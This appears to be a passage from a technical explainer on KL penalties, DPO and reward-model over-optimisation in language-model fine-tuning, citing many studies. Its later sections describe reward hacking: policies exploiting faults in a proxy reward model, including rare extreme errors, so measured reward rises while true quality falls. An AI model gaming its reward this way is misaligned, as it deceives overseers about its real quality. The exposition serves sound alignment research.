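K3 = ln( π(y) / ref(y) ) + ref(y) / π(y) − 1.

Both estimates are right on average when the responses come from the current model. But training uses the penalty's gradient, and differentiating an estimate that is right on average can give a gradient that is wrong on average. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in several open-source projects and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

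A small change in the parameters affects KL(tuned‖reference) by changing both how often the model gives each response and the log-ratio of each response. A developer can subtract β times the KL estimate from the response's reward, treating the estimate as a constant. Training then makes responses with a high estimate less likely, which accounts for the change in how often they appear. Alternatively, the developer can add the estimate to the loss. The software then differentiates the estimate while holding the sampled responses fixed, which accounts only for how the estimate changes for those responses.

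| Estimate | Placement | Average effect on training | Result in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | reduces KL(tuned‖reference), as intended | stable |
| K1 | loss | none | unstable |
| K3 | reward | reduces KL(tuned‖reference) but increases KL(reference‖tuned) | collapse |
| K3 | loss | reduces KL(reference‖tuned), token by token | stable |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average. It pushes down whichever response the model sampled. If the model gives C a probability of 0.1, then one time in ten it samples C and the loss pushes C's logit down with a strength of 0.9. The other nine times, it samples A or B and the loss pushes C's logit up with a strength of 0.1. These pushes average to zero, and the same is true for A and B. The reference model's probabilities don't affect the pushes, and a larger β only adds more noise. When Tang and Munos used this loss in a toy problem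 with 100 possible answers, the divergence it was supposed to reduce grew as the model drifted at random.

K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average, because the part it leaves out is exactly this part that averages to zero.

With K3 in the loss, the logarithm again has a gradient that averages zero. All the restraint comes from the correction, whose average gradient is that of KL(reference‖tuned). Tang and Munos call this incidental, since the correction is meant to reduce the variance of the estimate. Doubling the correction would keep the estimate right on average but double the restraint on the model.

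Putting K3 in the reward is worse. Shah and colleagues derived that it contributes the intended gradient plus the gradient of KL(reference‖tuned) with the wrong sign. For single-token answers, the penalty is in effect KL(tuned‖reference) minus KL(reference‖tuned). The model from the first KL example, which answered A nine times in ten and had almost dropped C, had divergences of 0.39 and 0.73. Its penalty would be −0.34, a bonus for abandoning an answer that the reference model gives.

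Many programs apply the KL loss to a response one token at a time and so ignore how each token affects the ones after it. A tuned model might open its answers with text that is likely under the reference model, then continue with text that is very unlikely under it. A correct gradient would lower the probability of the opening because of what follows it. Tang and Munos show that a token-by-token loss gives at best part of the full gradient.

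### How much the estimator matters

Shah and colleagues tested the four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both models on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The models sampled five responses to each question, and all the training data were on-policy.

Using K1 in the loss made training unstable for the Llama model at every β except 0.1, and for the Qwen model at β = 1. When Qwen's training was stable, the model scored about as well as it did with no penalty, as expected if the penalty's gradient is zero. Using K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse in both models at every β.

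The other two combinations were stable, and K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6.2 percent on two sets of maths problems and 19.1 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology, which the training hadn't covered. For Llama, the relative gains were 15.9 percent in maths and 3.7 percent in the sciences.

The scores alone don't prove that the biased gradient caused the lower scores with K3 in the loss. K3 in the loss restrains a different quantity, so the same β may not restrain the model equally. Both methods scored higher when β was lower, and KL(reference‖tuned) stayed smaller with K3 in the loss, so stronger restraint could explain some of its disadvantage. Shah and colleagues say that their measurements of drift and entropy don't directly explain the gap.

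Another of their experiments supports this reading. Putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, even for K3. At β = 0.1, all three versions with a correct gradient did better than the version with K3 only in the loss. K1 in the reward did best in maths, while K3 in both places did best in the sciences.

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards on the same maths questions, using β = 0.001. K3 in the loss achieved about the same reward for a given amount of drift as the correct gradient did. They suggest that the model stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of KL were nearly equal. A penalty that weak also has little effect on training, whether or not its gradient is correct.

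The difference was large when they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, which it initially resembled much less. The correct token-by-token gradient steadily reduced the divergence, and the full gradient for whole responses reduced it faster. Using K3 in the loss hardly reduced it at all.

Readers therefore can't tell from a published β alone how tightly the penalty restrained the model. K1 in the loss imposes no restraint at any β. K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, can be looser than the intended penalty at one β and tighter at another. In the three-answer example, it would let C rise to 0.32 at β = 1, where the intended penalty stops it at 0.23, but it would stop C at 0.91 at β = 0.1, where the intended penalty lets it reach 0.9996. Shah and colleagues list the options that select K1 in the reward in three popular training libraries.

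None of the four combinations has a correct gradient when the responses come from an older copy of the model. Shah and colleagues still found that the penalty helped in this setting. When they trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles, training was unstable without a penalty but stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, both with β = 0.005.

### Limits on the size of a step

RL algorithms often include another restraint that resembles the reference penalty but measures distance from a different model. PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, compares each token's probability after an update with its probability under the current policy, the version of the model that sampled the responses. PPO usually limits this change by clipping, which means that once the ratio of the two probabilities passes a set limit, such as 1.2, further increases no longer improve the training objective. Some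 versions of PPO instead penalize KL divergence from the current policy.

According to *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026), clipping keeps a single update from badly damaging the model, while the reference penalty guards against reward hacking, in which the model earns high scores for poor responses.

Clipping limits how much the model can change in each round but not in total, because each round's limit is relative to the model the previous round produced. A token with a probability of 0.1 can rise to 0.12 in one round and 0.144 in the next. After twelve rounds at the limit, its probability is 0.89.

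The same is true of a KL penalty towards the previous round. Suppose that only C earns a reward, β is 1 and every round reaches its own optimum. Each round multiplies the odds of C by 2.72, so its probability is 0.23 after one round, 0.45 after two and 0.9996 after ten. A penalty towards a fixed reference gives the same probabilities at β = 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so ten rounds permit as much drift as a single fixed-reference penalty a tenth as strong.

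A run with only a step limit therefore has no fixed target like π*. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the Bayesian result probably doesn't hold for restraints built into the update, or for a run that a developer stops once the KL divergence reaches a threshold. Periodically replacing the reference model with the current one also weakens the restraint on total drift, because each replacement resets the measured distance to zero. Shah and colleagues note that such resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

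The two restraints can also conflict. As training moves the current policy away from the starting model, the next update has to stay close to both, and He and colleagues argue that this leaves less room for improvement. They replace the two restraints with a weighted average of KL penalties, with weight α on distance from the starting model and 1 − α on distance from the current policy. They prove that this is the same as a single penalty on distance from a blend of the two models.

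On 1,000 test prompts about helpfulness, a large Qwen model acting as judge preferred the standard PPO model's answers to the starting model's 80.9 percent of the time. Replacing clipping with the blended penalty raised this to 88.4 percent. A weaker penalty could explain part of that gain. If the rewards stay the same and every round reaches its optimum, the blended penalty leads to the same result as an ordinary reference penalty of strength αβ, which is weaker than β. But He and colleagues also measured a higher reward at the same distance from the starting model, so a weaker penalty can't explain the whole gain.

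## What a model learns from preferences

A program can check a maths answer and reward the model for getting it right, but no program can check whether a condolence letter has the right tone. People can often tell which of two letters is better, and developers train models on these choices, either through a reward model and RL or directly with DPO.

### Fitting a reward model

Both methods usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

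σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the judge is equally likely to pick either. If the rewards differ by 1, the judge picks the higher-reward response 73 percent of the time, and if they differ by 3, it does so 95 percent of the time.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to train a reward model. The developer often starts from a copy of the SFT model and adds a layer that outputs a single score for a whole response. The loss for one comparison is −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. If the reward model gives the preferred letter 0.5 and the rejected one 1.5, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient pushes the first score up and the second down, each with strength 0.73. Once the preferred letter leads by 3, the strength is only 0.05.

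The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. For the same reason, the reward model learns nothing from a comparison about what the two responses share. If both letters give the wrong date for the funeral, the judge's choice can't show that the date is wrong. The reward model can learn that only from pairs in which one letter gives the right date.

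The developer then runs RL against this reward model, with a KL penalty for diverging from the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also keeps the policy's responses close to those the reward model scores accurately.

### Deriving the DPO loss

For a given reward, the best policy under the KL penalty is π*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

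r(y) = β · ln( π*(y) / ref(y) ) + β · ln Z.

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and both contain the same β · ln Z. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β · ln( π*(y₁) / ref(y₁) ) − β · ln( π*(y₂) / ref(y₂) ).

The three-answer example from the KL penalty shows this. At the optimum for β = 1, the probability of C rose from 0.1 to 0.232 and that of A fell from 0.5 to 0.427. The log-ratios are +0.84 for C and −0.16 for A. Their difference is 1, which equals the difference between the two rewards.

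DPO puts the model being trained, π, in place of π* and inserts the result into the reward model's loss. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

−ln σ( β · [ ln( π(y⁺) / ref(y⁺) ) − ln( π(y⁻) / ref(y⁻) ) ] ).

For each pair, DPO needs only four probabilities, one for each of the two responses under the model and under the frozen reference. The developer doesn't need to sample responses during training. DPO and RL have the same optimal policy if judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the comparisons cover all possible responses, but real datasets cover very few of those responses.

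### The push from one pair

The quantity in square brackets is the margin. The gradient raises ln π(y⁺) and lowers ln π(y⁻), both with the weight β · σ(−β · margin). At the start of training, the model equals the reference, so the margin is zero and the weight is β/2. The weight approaches β when the model strongly favours the rejected response and shrinks towards zero as the model increasingly favours the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

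When answers are one word long and judges prefer C to A, the gradient always pushes C's logit up and A's down equally hard, and leaves the logits of answers outside the pair, such as B, unchanged, whatever the current probabilities. By contrast, SFT on C pushed B's logit down by 0.4, even though B was correct.

Text shared by two longer responses can cancel out of the margin. If both letters open with the same sentence, for example, its tokens have the same probabilities in both and cancel exactly. The pair then provides no direct training signal about that sentence, although training on other text can still affect its probability.

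### A margin without a level

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, so it doesn't fix the probability of either one. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has moved the preferred response's log-ratio from 0 to −2 and the rejected response's from 0 to −12. The margin is now 10 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313, but the preferred response is only e^(−2), or about 0.14, times as likely as before. Log-ratios of +5 and −5 would give the same loss.

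If the two responses each began with a probability of 40 percent, the preferred one now has 5.4 percent and the rejected one has almost zero. The other responses together have risen from 20 percent to about 95 percent, and the loss for this pair contains no term for them.

The β in the DPO loss comes from a KL penalty, but it may not restrain the model as that penalty would. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same loss also follows from a penalty that counts only the responses in the dataset. A full KL divergence can't be negative, but individual terms can be, like the −0.14 for B in the first KL example. A penalty that includes only some terms can therefore reward the model for making those responses less likely. Each term is lowest when the response's probability falls to 1/e, or about 37 percent,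 of its reference value. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as both responses in a pair, the optimum under this partial penalty lowers the probability of both to that level or below. The proof doesn't cover the path that training takes.

### Likelihood displacement

Preferred responses can become less likely even as the loss falls, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

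In a minimal experiment, DPO lowered the probability of the preferred answer, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in favour of the opposite answer. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. The model had a short round of SFT on the preferred tokens, then DPO on one prompt, and the experiment was repeated with ten different prompts. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

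The logits for "No" and "Yes" can't move independently because the same parameters produce both. As a simplification, suppose a model places Yes, No and Never at −1, 1 and 1.5 on a scale of negativity, and multiplies each word's position by an internal number that depends on the prompt to get its logit. Training the model to prefer No to Never pushes that number in the direction of 1 − 1.5, or −0.5. If the number changes by −0.5, the logit of Never falls by 0.75, that of No falls by 0.5 and that of Yes rises by 0.5. No gains on Never as intended, but Yes becomes more likely. Real models use vectors with thousands of entries, but Razin and colleagues derive the same effect for them. Subtracting the vectors of two similar words removes much of the meaning they share, and what remains can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

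The effect also appeared when Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. They then scored each preference pair by how similar the model's internal vectors were for the two responses. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response.

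### Remedies tested in 2026

Discarding similar pairs also discards whatever the model could have learned from them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ComPO, a method that keeps such pairs but doesn't apply the DPO loss to them. ComPO makes small random changes to the parameters, checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the yes-or-no results into an update. It improved on existing direct methods across several model families, including on win rates adjusted for answer length.

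A second remedy is to change the relative weight of the push that raises the preferred response and the push that lowers the rejected one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, point out that parameter changes that make the preferred response more likely usually do the same for the rejected one, so pushing the rejected response down also lowers the preferred one. Suppose the rejected response's gradient is 1.5 times as long as the preferred one's, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. DPO weights the two pushes equally, so the preferred response gains 1 from the upward push but loses 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, from the downward push, and falls overall. If the upward push gets 1.5 times the weight of the downward one, the preferred response gains 1.5 and still loses 1.2, so it rises while the rejected response continues to fall.

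This reward calibration raised the average benchmark score of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B from 24.3 to 36.4, but it did so by fixing a failed training run. The uncalibrated model scored 22.7 on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25. A model trained with DDRO, another uncalibrated method, had the same scores as the uncalibrated DPO model on ARC and two other tests, as would happen if both models always picked the same option. On Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary DPO worked, calibration added 0.5 points.

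Pipano and colleagues changed the loss. Their method, SquaredPO, divides β by the ratio of a response's current probability to its reference probability, so the restraint tightens as the response becomes less likely. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the starting model's. The DPO model's win rate fell from 51.8 percent after the first epoch to 34.7 percent after the fourth, while SquaredPO's stayed near 51 percent. SquaredPO prevented the decline, but at 51 percent its model had hardly improved on the starting model.

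After the first epoch, DPO had lowered the probability of the preferred responses more than SquaredPO had, yet its win rate was one point higher. The difference in win rate was not statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that the larger drop in probability made the summaries worse.

The preferred response can become less likely even when training reaches the optimum. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and judges compare only A and B, correctly preferring B. At β = 0.1, the optimum under the KL penalty lowers B's probability from 40 percent to 2.6 percent, because C is better still and takes 97 percent. The preferred response in a dataset is often the better of two mediocre ones, and a model that learns to write good answers should produce it less often. Developers therefore can't tell whether training is going wrong from the likelihood of the preferred response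 alone. They also have to look at which responses are replacing it.

### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

A reward model can score responses that were not in the comparisons it was trained on. If the language model starts to produce "Yes" instead of "No" during RL, the reward model may give "Yes" a low score. DPO on a fixed set of pairs has no such feedback, so its results depend more on where the pairs come from.

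In the standard recipe, the reference model generates both responses, and a judge labels them before training starts. Developers often reuse public datasets with responses from other models instead. When the model that generated the responses isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first run SFT on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference and the data. But even pairs from the reference model become outdated as the model being trained changes.

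Online preference training samples new pairs from the current model and has a person or another model label them. If "Yes" has become the model's usual answer, it appears in the new pairs, and the labeler can reject it. The developer has to pay for new labels in every round. New pairs don't remove the similarity problem, because two responses from the same model may be very alike.

Another option is to keep the old labels and use new samples only to measure drift. Estimating KL(tuned‖reference) requires samples from the tuned model but no judgements. If the probability of "Yes" has risen from 0.05 to 0.9, every "Yes" in the sample adds 2.9 nats to the estimate, even though the word appears in no preference pair. The online version of ComPO uses this estimate to limit its steps. Its theory requires the preference data to cover only responses that a policy near the reference might produce,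 whereas purely offline training needs data covering every response the policy could learn to produce. A small KL does not guarantee that the data has even the narrower coverage.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs no judges. It takes the preferred response from an SFT dataset, samples the rejected one from an earlier version of the model and applies the DPO loss. When the model's responses become indistinguishable from those in the dataset, there is no consistent difference left to learn. SPIN can therefore bring a model up to the level of its demonstrations, but it doesn't train the model towards responses that judges would prefer to those demonstrations. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) found that SPIN could be unstable. Adding a KL penalty towards the original model and drawing the rejected responses from a mixture of earlier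 versions each helped on some tasks.

### Which stage sets a model's opinions

The rule that a model learns only from the differences between the responses in a pair implies that preference training should hardly change its stance on immigration if both responses in most pairs take the same side. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested this by tracking models' opinions through SFT and then through preference optimisation.

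The experiments started with four pretrained models, Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. SFT used either WildChat, which contains real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. Preference training then used UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, two common preference datasets, with PPO, DPO or SimPO. SimPO drops the reference model and aims for the preferred response's average log-probability per token to exceed the other response's by a set margin.

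The test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that an answer supported, opposed or took no side on the topic. The model's stance was the average of these probabilities. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92 percent of them.

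SFT changed stances quickly. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share came within the margin of error of its peak after 9 percent of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 but raised support for immigration by 0.15. The datasets lean the same way, although neither was designed to teach opinions. Of the WildChat conversations on the test topics, 72 percent were neutral, mostly because the chatbot had declined to take a side, while 67 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

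In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, values usually shifted less during preference training than during SFT, but the paper's phrase "minimal to no value drift" understates some of the UltraFeedback results. DPO changed support by 0.07 or less on abortion, immigration and climate action. But SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18, and PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20. The shift of 0.27 is smaller than the 0.38 that WildChat produced in SFT but larger than Alpaca's 0.15.

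In most pairs from both preference datasets, the two responses took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style. To see what happens when the stances differ, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supporting responses as preferred in one version of the dataset and the opposing responses as preferred in the other. For Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat, the share of answers taking the preferred stance changed as follows.

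| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

When the two responses in each preference pair differ clearly, DPO can reverse the stance a model learned in SFT. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO moves a model only partway when the preferred stance opposes the SFT stance, but on abortion it moved the model almost completely to opposition. SimPO fits their description better, since it strengthened support and hardly ever produced opposition.

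They attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty. But when the same model had gone through SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition on these topics by 0.35 to 0.42, and it moved the model further than DPO did on immigration and climate action. Sampling may explain part of the difference, because RL can reward an opposing answer only if the model gives one. The WildChat model rarely took a side, while the Alpaca model must have opposed these topics at least 13 percent of the time, since DPO later cut its opposition by at least that much. The paper also prints identical shifts for Qwen3-4B after Alpaca, probably by mistake, so the Alpaca figures are evidence about only one model.

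Different learning rates also weaken the comparison between algorithms. Each rate was common for its method, but DPO's was twenty times that of PPO and SimPO, so some of DPO's larger effect may come from larger steps.

### A failure that SFT left in place

Preference training was the decisive stage in a different case. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) studies replies that comfort people without helping them. For example, someone who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first, and the model tells them to take time to process it and lean on friends. To detect such replies, raters ignore the purely supportive sentences and judge whether the rest answers the question.

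Ariel and Laban applied the test to three published versions of OLMo-2 7B, using 65 scenarios that combined distress with a hard practical constraint. The raw model and the version after SFT each failed 34 scenarios (52.3 percent), while the version after DPO failed 9 (13.8 percent). Two language models scored the responses, and in the wider study such judges agreed only moderately with outside human raters on this measure. Random scoring errors are unlikely to explain so large a drop, but a bias shared by both judges could explain some of it.

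SFT did help with the opposite failure, in which the model offers solutions to someone who wants only sympathy. Most of that improvement came before DPO.

These results are compatible with those of Bhatia and colleagues. A judge comparing two replies for helpfulness has little reason to reward a stance on immigration, but good reason to prefer concrete steps to reassurance alone. Pairs in which the preferred reply gives concrete steps and the other only reassures would teach the model to give practical help even if SFT had not. To confirm this, we would need to check how often the pairs used to train OLMo-2 differed in this way.

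### Generalisation and variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that RLHF models performed better than SFT models on inputs unlike their training data, but gave less varied answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review, also describes good generalisation to new prompts and a narrow range of outputs. It adds that RLHF can damage calibration, which is how closely the probability a model assigns to its answers matches how often they are right.

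Theory now supports part of the finding on generalisation. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on the gap between performance on the training data and on new data, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the data cover those features well enough. The limit halves when the number of examples quadruples. Such a guarantee normally applies to new examples from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't explain why RLHF would beat SFT on unfamiliar ones.

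The loss of variety is easier to explain, since the optimum under a weak KL penalty concentrates on the highest-scoring answers.

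## How strongly to hold a model back

A developer can set β too high or too low. In the earlier example where only C earns a reward, the optimum gives C a probability of 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.9996 at β = 0.1. If C is the right answer, β = 1 prevents most of the useful learning, but if C is a bad answer that a faulty reward model scores too highly, β = 0.1 makes the model give it almost every time. The developer has to choose β without knowing exactly where the reward is wrong.

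### Over-optimisation curves

Over-optimisation means that true quality falls while the measured reward keeps rising. Tracking it with human judges takes a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the true quality and used 90,000 of its comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO with no KL penalty to train a GPT-3 model of 1.2 billion parameters, which had already been through SFT, to score highly with a proxy. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

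They measured distance as d = √KL(tuned‖start). KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew at a fairly steady rate. The gain in gold score over the starting model fitted the curve

R(d) = d · (α − γ · ln d).

The constants α and γ are fitted to data. α describes how fast quality rises at first, and γ describes how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that gain. (The paper writes β instead of γ, but that β is unrelated to the strength of a penalty.) Larger proxies had a smaller γ, while α hardly depended on the proxy's size.

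The curve peaks at d = exp(α/γ − 1), where the gain is γ · d. With invented constants of α = 1 and γ = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79, after about 20 nats of drift. With γ = 0.3, it peaks at 3.09, after about 106 nats, so a moderately better reward model makes far more drift worthwhile. Whatever the constants, the gain returns to zero when the KL reaches e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. The formula can't be right very close to zero drift, where its slope becomes infinite.

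Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of n responses. Its KL from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Here the gold score fitted d · (α − γ · d), a form they chose from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed up to n = 60,000. RL reached a much higher KL than best-of-n for the same change in quality. A model can drift in ways that don't affect the reward, and this drift also adds to the KL. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too high or too low for another.

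Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model, but not the gold score. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have done. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

### How much drift the data can support

To see where the square root in d comes from, suppose the rewards of the starting model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Multiplying each response's probability by exp(reward/β) moves the curve up by σ²/β without changing its width. The KL divergence from the starting model is then σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain in average reward equals σ · √(2 · KL). With σ = 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the gain from 2 to 4 but quadruples the KL divergence from 2 nats to 8.

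That is the gain in the proxy reward being optimised. If the proxy's error were independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would rise by a fixed fraction of that gain and never fall. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold scores did fall, so the errors must have been of another kind.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the amount of preference data sets a second ceiling on the gain. M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve lies at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. The paper proves that the gain can't exceed roughly σ · √(2 · min(KL, ln 2M)) if every comparison is relevant to the prompt. Past ln 2M nats, more drift guarantees no further benefit and only exploits the proxy's mistakes. The ceiling rises slowly with more data, so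 going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 moves the matching KL budget from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and raises the largest possible gain by only 37 percent.

Aouad and colleagues checked the effect of M by repeating the gold-and-proxy design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses, and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak quality, a curve in ln M explained 99.0 percent, and a straight line in M explained 57.1 percent. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth than for the exact formula. It used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses instead of RL training. Since RL uses more KL for the same effect, the budgets in nats don't carry over to a PPO run.

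### The same hump without a reward model

DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. They also tested SLiC and IPO, two related methods that differ from DPO in how they treat the margin between preferred and rejected responses. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin widens. SLiC's loss stops falling once β times the margin reaches 1, and IPO's loss rises again above that point. At β = 0.1, SLiC and IPO therefore both aim for a margin of 10 nats.

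With all three methods, quality first rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference. In many runs with the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the best checkpoint came within the first quarter of one pass through the data, and quality then declined as KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest at the same settings and began to deteriorate almost immediately. Larger models deteriorated less, and the largest one trained with IPO hardly deteriorated.

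Gao and colleagues' curve also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the result is better evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that the curve needs a logarithmic term. The fall is probably caused by the gap in the DPO loss described earlier, which lets probability move to responses that nobody has judged.

In DPO, a given β means much the same across datasets because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the units of the reward. The developers of two well-known open models, Zephyr and Tülu 2, used β = 0.1. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tried smaller values on the SFT versions of those models. The quality columns below give each model's win rate (%) against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of about 800 instructions, corrected for answer length. The ranking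 columns give the percentage of held-out pairs in which the model gave the better response the higher probability.

| β | Zephyr's SFT model: quality | Ranking | Tülu 2's SFT model: quality | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5 | 9.4 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 51.3 | 10.0 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4 | 10.5 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5 | 7.9 | 60.5 |
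| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4 | degenerate text | 68.0 |

Both models did best with a β well below 0.1, though with 800 prompts a difference of about a point could be chance. The safe range was narrow, since at β = 0.01 the first model reached its best score but the second scored lower than it had before DPO.

The ranking columns show that neither model reliably gave the better response a higher probability at β = 0.1, because the penalty was too strong. Ranking kept improving as β fell, even at 0.005, where the text got worse or broke down. Liu and colleagues found that a small β also drastically changed the probabilities of a few tokens, which probably made the models unstable.

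Using a single β for the whole dataset may be part of the problem. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts β for each pair of responses. The method uses probabilities that DPO has already computed to estimate how the model's preference within a pair would change under a slightly smaller or larger β. If a smaller β would separate the two responses better, that pair gets a smaller β for that training step. Lee, Han and colleagues report better results than DPO on general chatbot tests.

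### Why a KL limit can't repair a wrong reward

The penalty depends only on how the model's probabilities have changed and contains no information about whether the reward is right. Suppose A is right and B is wrong, but the reward model gives B a 1 and the other answers a 0. At the optimum, B's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.64 with β = 1 and to 0.9999 with β = 0.1, and A becomes less likely in both cases. Every finite β makes B more likely relative to A than it was before training, so in this example a stronger penalty reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

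Rare, extreme errors in the reward model are worse, because a model can exploit them with very little drift. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's responses triggers a fault in the reward model and scores 10,000. If the tuned model gives this response once in a thousand attempts and is otherwise unchanged, its average reward rises by about 10 even though the other 999 responses are no better for the user, and KL(tuned‖start) is only about 0.006 nats.

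*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the reward distribution has a heavy tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high reward, almost no drift and no more real quality than the starting model. To raise the average reward by c using responses that score X, the model must produce them with a frequency of about c/X. This causes drift of roughly c/X times the logarithm of how rare those responses were in the starting model. If rarity grows exponentially with the score, the logarithm grows as fast as X and the drift stays near c. If rarity grows more slowly, the tail is heavy and the drift shrinks towards zero as X grows.

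But they also proved that if the error has a light tail and is independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the optimum gets better without limit as β falls. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think it fails in practice.

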